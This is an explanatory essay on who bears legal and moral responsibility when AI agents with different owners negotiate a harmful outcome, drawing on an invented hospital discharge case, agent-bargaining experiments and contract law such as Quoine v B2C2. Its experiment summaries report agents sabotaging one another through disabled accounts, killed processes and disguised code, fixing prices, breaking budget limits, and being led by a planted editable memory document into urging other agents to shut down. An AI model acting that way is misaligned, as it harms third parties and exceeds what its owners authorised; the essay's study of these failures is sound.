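# Who is responsible when AI agents with different owners negotiate a harmful decision

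## What does it mean for a decision to emerge from a negotiation between agents?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal with little human involvement. Businesses and consumers have begun to let agents negotiate for them, sometimes with another party's agent. The agents exchange offers and may agree on terms that neither side had in mind at the start. These terms are often harmless, but when they harm someone, courts, regulators and the injured person have to work out who is responsible for a decision that no single agent or person made.

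Specialists have not agreed on an exact definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, put the question of liability to a working group of more than 20 lawyers. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent usually plans, decides and acts over several steps towards a goal set by a user. A large language model typically does the planning. Tools, which are mostly ordinary programs, let the agent query a database, send a message or change a setting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent". But according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents.

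### The people behind an agent

An agent's owner is the person or organisation it negotiates for, regardless of who built it. A hospital that rents its agent from a software company is the owner in this sense. Legal writers mostly call the owner the "principal".

European law instead distinguishes deployers from providers. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their authority, except in personal non-professional activity. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged. An organisation that owns an agent will normally also be its deployer. A patient who uses their own agent to dispute a bill with an insurer is not a deployer, because that use is personal.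 A hospital that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

"Maker" is a looser term that covers any company that built the agent, its underlying model or one of its tools. IMDA's paper distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that supply tools, those that run platforms for building agents and those that assemble the finished product, so one agent can easily have four makers.

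### How agents reach an agreement

Liang and Xu (2026) mention in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers. They set up the simplest form of bargaining, in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent take turns. The contract has two terms, a quantity and a total payment. One agent proposes both figures, and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer. If neither has accepted after ten rounds, the talks end and neither side earns anything. The buyer's agent knows whether demand for the goods is strong or weak, while the seller's agent knows only that the two are equally likely. Each agent follows a written prompt, which Liang and Xu treat as its mandate. The mandate includes an order to refuse any offer that would lose money.

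*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes the same kind of exchange using a fixed set of message types. An offer contains the proposed terms and its turn number, an acceptance identifies the accepted offer, and a rejection ends the talks. The agents have an agreement once one accepts the terms the other has offered. Neither agent can see the other's instructions or reasoning.

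One of their test cases shows why the result is hard to predict from either agent's instructions alone. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent gains two points from each unit of A and one from each unit of B, and the second agent's values are the reverse. If each takes all of the good it values more, they score 400 points between them. An even split of both goods scores 300. Each agent's instructions give only its own values, so neither set is enough to identify the better division. The outcome depends on both sets of instructions and on the offers the agents happen to exchange.

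*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the most common method for negotiations among three or more agents, the stacked alternating offers protocol. Under this protocol, any agent may accept the latest offer or make a new one. By the time every agent has accepted, the terms may have come from several of them. A decision emerges from a negotiation when its terms came from several agents' offers and no owner fixed all of them beforehand. Anyone with a complete record of the messages could still trace each term to the agent that introduced it.

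Many of the systems people call multi-agent are teams of agents with one owner. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents that break up a task and collaborate on it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a common arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands out work to the rest. A hospital might have one agent for beds and another for drugs. If their joint plan is bad, the hospital can change the instructions of both because it owns them.

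Delegation differs from negotiation even when it crosses company lines. Srinivasan, in a blog post on liability for multi-agent systems, describes an agent built by one company that passes a subtask to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third company's agent. No person chose that combination, and often nobody records what passed at each handoff, but all the work serves one user's request. *LLM-X* (2026), a design for communication among personal agents, supports both delegation and negotiation. To delegate, an agent issues a call for proposals with a deadline, and a selection rule picks among the bids. To negotiate, two agents trade counterproposals until they agree or stop. A bidder offers to do a task that someone else has defined, whereas negotiating agents dispute the terms on behalf of owners whose interests differ. The two can occur together. During a negotiation, for example,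 an insurer's agent might delegate a search of medical guidelines to another company's agent.

### The home-infusion case

In an invented example, a hospital patient with a bloodstream infection needs intravenous antibiotics, which can continue at home with an infusion pump and visiting nurses. Three agents from different makers settle the treatment plan, one acting for the hospital, one for the patient's health insurer and one for a home-care company. The insurer's part in the negotiation is a form of prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The home-care company's agent also sets the alarm limits on the pump.

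The hospital's agent first asks for ten inpatient days, a second blood test before discharge and three nurse checks a day at home. The agents then negotiate three independent cuts.

| Term | Hospital's opening request | Agreed plan | Agent that made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stay | 10 days | 6 days | Insurer's |
| Second blood test before discharge | Yes | No | Hospital's |
| Nurse checks at home | 3 a day | 1 a day | Home-care company's |

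Each agent stays within its instructions. A hospital physician approves the plan based on a one-line summary. The infection returns on day eight, when the patient would still have been in hospital under the original request. Under the home-care arrangements it is detected late, and the patient suffers a loss of €300,000.

All three owners can say that they did not choose this plan. The insurer disputed only the length of the stay and left testing and nursing to others. The hospital asked for all three safeguards and gave up one itself. The home-care company decided how often its own nurses would call, but played no part in the early discharge or the missing test. Each can add that the other two safeguards might have caught the relapse in time if they had been kept.

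All of this accurately describes who wrote which term, but it is less convincing as a denial of consent. Each owner's agent accepted the finished plan, and each owner had given its agent instructions loose enough to allow it. The hospital has the weakest case of the three because one of its physicians approved the plan, though the summary told the physician little. Still, nothing in the facts suggests that anyone considered the combined effect of the three cuts, which left the patient with so little protection.

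A better record of the talks would not remove the difficulty. IMDA's working group distinguished two problems. The first is that cost, time or trade secrecy may keep the facts out of reach, and the second is that even with all the facts, it may be unclear who is to blame and in what proportion. The home-infusion case has only the second problem, since the table shows every cut and who made it, but who should pay is still an open question. Larger systems are likely to have both. *Operational Agency* (2026) concludes that when an agent on a platform picks up strategies from thousands of others, its harmful conduct may not trace back to any single principal's choices.

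### Paying, explaining and deserving blame

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about legal liability, accountability or moral responsibility. Legal liability concerns who must pay or bear some other legal consequence. Accountability concerns who must explain what happened and put it right. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes it as an expectation that organisations can give reasons for their decisions and, after a bad outcome, act to secure a better one in future. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* treats it as a matter of whether a person is connected to an action and its consequences in a way that makes it appropriate to hold them to account. It distinguishes this from merely causing something and from having a duty, such as a lawyer's duties to a client.

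The three need not fall on the same party. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, the insurer might have to pay even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. The hospital might owe the patient an explanation, and future patients a change in its agent's instructions, even if a court ordered it to pay nothing. The physician might deserve some blame for approving a plan without reading it, while an employer bore the cost.

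The plea "we did not choose this plan" is strongest against blame, and philosophers recognized the difficulty of assigning blame for collective decisions long before AI agents existed. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits Dennis Thompson with one of the first statements of the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the results. An individual may still be responsible in such cases, even if nobody can identify them. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* examines a more troubling possibility, a responsibility void, in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but no member is.

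*Being implicated* describes a similar case. A beam has pinned a man to the floor of his collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him call and walk on, and he dies. It would have taken two of them to lift the beam, so no single passer-by's indifference explains the death. Indignation at all three still seems fitting, because each ignored a cry for help. The owners in the home-infusion case are harder to blame, because a shorter stay, one fewer test or fewer visits may each have been defensible with the other safeguards in place, and no owner ignored anything as obvious as a cry for help.

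A court can order someone to pay without settling whether responsibility voids exist, but it needs a defendant, and the negotiation as a whole cannot be one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which accepts that no single agent may be fully responsible for a distributed decision, finds a precedent in corporate law, where liability falls on the firm as a single legal entity, not on its individual employees. The precedent fits a team of agents inside one hospital quite well but fits the home-infusion case badly, because the hospital, the insurer and the home-care company only reached an agreement and did not form a firm. The agents cannot be defendants either because, as IMDA's group agreed, they are not legal persons. That leaves the three owners, the makers and the physician, each involved in only part of what happened.

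### The patient's position and the owners'

An owner can lose from a negotiation too. Suppose the home-care company's agent had agreed to nurse visits at a price below their cost. The company would have a contract with an identifiable partner. It could keep its agent's record of the talks and tighten the agent's instructions before the next negotiation. It could also have protected itself in advance. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases only once a week, so it writes a right to reverse purchases within a week into its contracts. The home-care company also took the risk of a bad bargain in return for the savings it hoped to make from automation.

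The patient had none of these protections and took no part in the talks. The EU AI Act's *Recital 13 Deployer* acknowledges that the use of an AI system may affect people other than its deployer, but this does not give them a claim for money. Contract law offers limited help. IMDA's group, which worked mainly from Singapore law, described the ordinary rule of privity, under which only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If the hospital and the home-care company had promised each other to cover the cost of a missed relapse, the patient generally could not sue on that promise. The patient may have separate contracts with the hospital and the insurer, but those need not mention nurse checks at home.

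If contract law gives the patient no remedy, the patient must turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the patient to show that a particular party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The records that might show this belong to the parties the patient would be suing, the three owners and the agents' makers.

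## What happens when agents with different owners bargain?

People harmed by a negotiation between agents rarely see its records, but researchers who stage one can read both sides' instructions and every message. In most of these experiments, agents bargain over prices or share limited resources, with far less at stake than in the home-infusion case. The experiments still show several ways that dealings between agents go wrong, and in some of these nobody is obviously to blame.

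### An office market run by agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting their owners. In the market whose deals the employees later honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

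Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know which copy was real or how the copies differed.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. An Opus agent also got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the comparison may overstate the effect on prices if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

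The people who did worse barely noticed. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

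Fault is hard to find in the $38 sale. The buyer's agent was entitled to bargain, and a low price does not prove that the seller's agent was careless. The seller at least bore the loss personally. In the home-infusion case, the patient could lose days in hospital if the hospital's agent were weaker than the insurer's. If the hospital never noticed the difference, it would have no reason to replace the agent.

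Telling an agent to bargain harder may not protect its owner. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on an agent's chance of a sale or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on what it earned. Liang and Xu instead told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay, and this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. The results are compatible because a request to be tough is vague, while Liang and Xu's setting was a number both agents knew. Anyone judging an owner's care would therefore need to look at the specific instructions as well as the choice of model.

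The more capable agent does not always win either. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got the larger share. But Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to flagships from the other two companies, while Google's kept 48% as a seller. An owner could buy a highly capable model and still be outbargained, which makes it harder to call the purchase careless.

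### Broken budgets and other costly errors

Some losses are much easier to trace. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and real estate, using real retail prices. The buyer's agent was given its user's budget and told to reject any price above it, while the seller's agent was given an estimate of the wholesale cost and told to reject any price below that. Nine models played both roles against one another at five budget levels, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

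Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are only a historical record. The researchers used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, as their baseline. When a weaker model represented the seller, the seller received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst pairing. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more.

The agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget at an overall rate of about 12% and sold below cost at about 8%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. The researchers set some budgets below cost so that the right move was to walk away, but some agents kept haggling until the rounds ran out, wasting computing time.

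Other losses depended on what both agents did. Many buyers' agents disclosed their budget when the seller's agent asked for it, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. The failure is fairly easy to place on the buyer's side, because the seller's agent did its job, while the buyer's agent revealed its user's budget and overpaid.

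More recent work suggests that the best models now make fewer of these errors. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagships. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent. The researchers set the opponent's private price limit and strategy, and its behaviour followed fixed rules, so they could attribute differences in results to the agent under test. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained and how well they kept to the rules.

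When an agent exceeds its budget, an investigator can compare the limit in its instructions with the price in the agreement. This traces the error to one agent, though the responsible person could be the owner who deployed it or a maker who supplied it. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models automatically check whether a contract is profitable. An owner who left out this simple check would be easier to fault than one whose agent merely got a poor price. Whether the owner can get out of the agreement is a separate question of contract law.

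### Agents that set one another off

An agent can also go wrong because of what another agent sends it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and access to a group chat, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Several of the agents triggered one another's behaviour, although they were not bargaining.

In one test, a researcher who owned neither of two agents, Ash and Flux, told them to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested.

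Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat group and to keep a link to it in Ash's memory. The researcher could edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link, unprompted, to another agent, Jarvis, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

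In a third case, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking for confirmation through the supposedly stolen account, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If the warning had been true, both would have made the same mistake.

Shapira and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. Their own cases are easier to trace because a known researcher started each chain and the team kept the messages. They leave open how much the owner of a triggered agent should answer for. An owner who lets an agent take standing instructions from a document that strangers can edit has arguably made a mistake, whoever wrote the harmful rule. The cases are also imperfect evidence about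 agents with separate owners, because Doug and Mira belonged to the same person, and the paper refers to a single owner when it describes an earlier incident involving Ash and Flux.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a sharper conflict, between agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

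Each order was reasonable by itself. If one company had issued all three, it could have noticed the contradiction, but three separate owners might have had no chance to see one another's orders. However, an order to rewrite a program does not authorize an attack on someone else's account, so responsibility for the sabotage can be assigned even if responsibility for the original clash cannot.

### One owner's team and several users' agents

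Two studies from late 2026 compare groups of agents with a single agent. In the first, the agents work as a team toward a common goal, while in the second, each agent serves a different user.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026; a different Srinivasan wrote the blog post on delegation) followed up on the finding in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

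In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two.

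Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of this. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, recommending news articles, the safety gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well.

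Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

A single owner can adopt that remedy immediately. Running such a team with nobody in charge of overall safety would be an identifiable omission by the owner, even if every agent did its own part competently. But in the home-infusion case, the hospital cannot give its agent authority to rewrite the insurer's decisions, so the three owners would have to agree on a safety lead and its powers.

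Paliskara and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to that situation. They compared groups of agents, each serving a different user, with a single agent serving all the users. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for adding code to a software release. The groups did worse overall in all four settings, and when the agents couldn't communicate, they failed completely in two of them.

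In the group orders, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. In at least 94% of the completed group orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the message in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it often placed the order before reading its messages. It honoured the request much less often when it had not seen it.

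Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped here. When failed runs with the model Claude Opus 5 were tried again, 47% succeeded with one agent in charge and 46% succeeded with no change. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. A lead probably helped more in the sepsis task because the safety lead there had orders to check the whole system and the power to repair it, whereas the person placing a food order needs to know what the others want.

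This result also suggests someone else the injured person might hold responsible. If an insurer's agent finalized a treatment plan before reading a warning from the hospital's agent, the insurer might be at fault for acting too soon. The company that built the negotiation platform might also be at fault for letting an agreement take effect with messages unread.

A single agent for everyone is a useful benchmark, but it would be an awkward solution for a hospital and an insurer. They use separate agents partly because their interests conflict, and each would want to know which of them a shared agent favored. The users in *Worse Together* had different goals, but they were mostly dividing a common resource, so the study is better evidence about failed coordination between people with separate agents than about hard commercial bargaining.

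### Which failures leave someone at fault?

The experiments suggest four kinds of failure, which differ in how easily an investigator could find a fault.

| Kind of failure | Example | Whose agents? | Is there an identifiable fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's error | A buyer's agent exceeds its budget | Separate users, simulated | Usually, on the side of the agent that broke its limit |
| Mismatch between agents | An agent places an order before reading another's message | Separate users, simulated | Sometimes, in an agent's conduct or in the platform |
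| Unequal bargaining strength | A weaker agent sells a bike for $38 instead of $65 | Separate people, real goods | Rarely, unless someone had a duty to use a better agent |
| Bad joint result from individually acceptable moves | Each agent finishes its part, but nobody checks the whole | One team, simulated | Only if someone had a duty to check the combined result |

One case can fall into several categories. A weak agent may accept a poor price within its limits and then exceed the budget in the next deal. When one company owns both mismatched agents, responsibility usually leads back to whoever configured them. Researchers are developing automated ways to trace failures through agents' logs, but finding the step that went wrong does not show whether taking it was careless.

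The hardest cases are those in which every move looks acceptable. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clear example. Groups of nine agents chose between two services or waited, and at most eight requests could succeed. Each agent also received a random number. In two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether everyone in a group had the same number or each had a different one, but the groups with different numbers made better use of the services. An investigator who looked only at how often agents picked each service could barely tell which groups had done better.

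Similar agents can also make the same poor choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning avoided the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The agents in the home-infusion case made different choices, but the harm also came from how those choices combined.

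Agents can reach an outcome that suits every owner but hurts someone outside the talks. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight sellers' agents set prices for the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they didn't, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. Buyers lose either way. Competition law in most countries treats an agreement to fix prices as a wrong by each seller, but it generally allows a seller to follow a rival's public price.

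The agents in the home-infusion case also made an explicit agreement, but hospitals, insurers and home-care companies are allowed to agree on a treatment plan. To hold an owner responsible, the patient would need to show that the owner should have considered the combined effect of the three cuts.

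## Are the owners bound by what their agents agreed?

Contract law in many countries treats an agent's act as the act of a particular person, a rule called attribution. Under this rule, an owner that regrets a deal can't escape it by arguing that only its software agreed. Attribution can bind a hospital, an insurer and a home-care company to a deal that none of their staff negotiated, but it does much less to help a patient harmed by that deal.

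### Contracts that nobody reviewed

US law allowed software to make contracts for its owners long before companies had AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that acts or responds to messages without a person's review. The drafters mainly had in mind programs that followed preset rules, but in their official comments they anticipated software that could learn from experience and left courts free to take that ability into account when interpreting the definition.

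The Act removes only one objection to a contract, the lack of human involvement. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms mean, and a party can still argue that the contract is illegal or that it rests on fraud or a mistake.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can adopt. It approved the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, which resembles the American rule, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The same applies to steps taken under a contract, such as an automated rejection of an insurance claim.

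Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure applies. They might agree to it in a contract with each other or by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by such factors as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing. A hospital that rents its agent would normally be the user, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. The hospital could still bring a separate claim against the company if the agent was badly designed.

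Under Article 7, an unexpected result alone does not prevent an agent's action from being attributed to its owner. This gives an owner less protection than it might have with a human representative. An employee who exceeds their authority might not bind the employer, unless the employer made it look as if they had it. UNCITRAL regards an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. When a buyer's agent exceeds its budget, as some did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the purchase is still the buyer's act, and the buyer needs some other rule to avoid being bound by it.

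Article 8 offers such a rule, though countries may leave it out when they adopt the rest. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the owner could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. The parties can also agree to a different rule.

Suppose each nurse visit costs the home-care company €60. If its agent agrees to €50, the company has made a poor bargain, but the insurer has no reason to suspect an error. If the agent drops a zero and agrees to €6, the company could not reasonably have expected this, and the insurer should have realized that. Article 8 would release the company from the €6 price but not the €50 one.

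The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and there is little sign that countries have begun to do so. UNCITRAL's (2025) overview of enactments, dated 26 May, did not yet list it among the model laws it tracks. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt several UNCITRAL texts, including this one.

### Quoine v B2C2

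Without a special statute, courts have to apply the older law of mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided what its judges believed was the first case to raise a one-sided mistake in contracts made by trading programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders there, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped generating new orders, so the number of open orders fell.

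B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written it to base its prices on the orders already on the list. If there were too few, the program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two other customers had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April Quoine's system calculated that they might not be able to repay it and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

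Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A party can sometimes escape a contract if it was wrong about a fundamental term and the other party knew. If the other party only should have known, Singapore law also requires that it acted unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened.

Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They considered the period from the writing of the program until the contract was made, so a firm that discovered a mistake in that time and let its program keep trading could not plead ignorance. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something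 unexpected happened. The majority accepted this finding and upheld the trades. In their view, the customers had in any case been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. That was easy to answer here, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority's test ignored the state of the market when the contracts were made, which is normally central to deciding whether someone knew of a mistake.

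The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trader examining deals that the parties had chosen to leave to software. The parties could have negotiated a right to review the trades but did not. This is a good reason to hold people to ordinary bad bargains made by their programs, but it is less convincing when the price was wrong by a factor of 250, especially if the trades could still be reversed without harming anyone else. Mance's approach seems fairer in this case, though it makes the outcome of unusual trades less certain.

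### When nobody programmed the choice

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the 10-bitcoin price himself, so it made sense to ask why. AI agents are generally not deterministic, and the offer that causes a dispute may be one that nobody chose. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

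The majority's test is hard to apply to such an agent. One company may have trained its model and another may have built the product, while the owner wrote its instructions. Those instructions are probably the closest equivalent to Boonen's code. An order to exploit pricing errors would be strong evidence of knowledge, but an order to get the best price would prove little. IMDA's working group worried that an owner could then escape liability by pointing out that its agent had behaved unexpectedly.

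The majority's test also gives an owner a reason not to read its agent's messages, because if it discovers that the other side has made a mistake, it will find it harder to keep the benefit. Singapore courts partly address this by treating deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. But an owner that uses an agent to save staff time has an innocent reason for not reading every message.

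Unlike B2C2's program, an AI agent can notice the other side's mistake. The insurer's agent might write in its reasoning that the home-care company seems to have dropped a zero. *Quoine* does not settle whether the insurer would then count as knowing this too. If only human knowledge counts, the insurer can profit from a mistake its agent noticed without being treated as having known about it. If the agent's knowledge counts, courts will need to find out what the agent noticed, and IMDA's group warned that an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision.

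Mance's test avoids most of these problems because it depends on the result, and a €6 nurse visit looks wrong whatever kind of software agreed to it. IMDA's group saw uncertainty as the drawback, because the outcome would depend on what a court considered commercially reasonable. The test also helps only with glaring errors, and a reasonable buyer would not have taken the $38 bike sale in Anthropic's office market for a breakdown.

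The three approaches can be compared using the €6 nurse visit, assuming that the company finds the error before any nurse has called.

| Approach | What matters | Can the insurer insist on €6? |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | What the people who set up or ran the insurer's agent knew, or should have known, before the deal | Probably, unless they meant to exploit such errors or learned of this one in time |
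| Mance's dissent | Whether any reasonable insurer that saw the price would recognize a fundamental error | Probably not |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | Whether the insurer should have known that the company did not expect the price | Probably not |

Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach, but it does not fully resolve the disagreement in *Quoine*. The insurer could argue that it had no way of knowing about a deal that none of its staff had seen. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. UNCITRAL ultimately left the matter to judges.

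### Dividing the risk in advance

Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand what happens when an agent does something strange. Quoine had tried to do this with a risk statement on its website, which warned that the company might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But the court held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. The contract itself described completed orders as irreversible.

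*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers ready-made clauses for this purpose. The two drafters are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes improvements to European law, in a joint project with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not adopted. The drafters expect legislation based on the Model Law to take time and present contract terms as a quicker solution.

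Two businesses could put the clauses into a framework agreement that governs all their later deals, or a platform could include them in its rules. The parties first agree which automated systems each may use, by naming products, setting technical or functional requirements, or allowing any suitable system. Each party warrants (formally promises) that its system qualifies and that its settings match the limits in the contract. Both also agree not to challenge a deal solely because no human supervised it.

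The draft gives the parties three options for when one of them uses a system outside the agreed list. They can leave the matter to general law, treat it as a breach of contract, or hold that party to whatever its system agreed and require it to cover any resulting loss to the other side (an indemnity). Under the third option, if the home-care company quietly switched to a cheaper, unlisted agent, it would have to pay for any losses the switch caused the hospital.

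The basic rule on attribution resembles Article 7: each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The drafters then give four options for an "unexpected outcome":

- The party that used the system is not bound.
- That party must promptly object, and both sides review the action and may agree to set it aside.
- That party is not bound but must promptly notify the other side, and it may choose to accept the outcome instead.
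- That party can escape only by giving prompt notice, and it is bound if it fails to do so.

The second option gives little protection against a hostile partner, because the other side has to agree. A company in B2C2's position, with more than 3,000 bitcoin at stake, might refuse. The fourth option is clearer, but it pressures owners to check their agents' deals promptly.

Much also depends on what counts as unexpected. The draft has three possible definitions: an action outside the limits in the contract, outside the settings chosen by the user, or outside what the parties could reasonably have expected. In the home-infusion case, each agent stayed within its instructions, so the definition based on the user's settings would not help any of the owners, but the one based on reasonable expectations might. The hospital could say it expected its agent to give up one safeguard, but not to accept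 a plan that had lost three safeguards.

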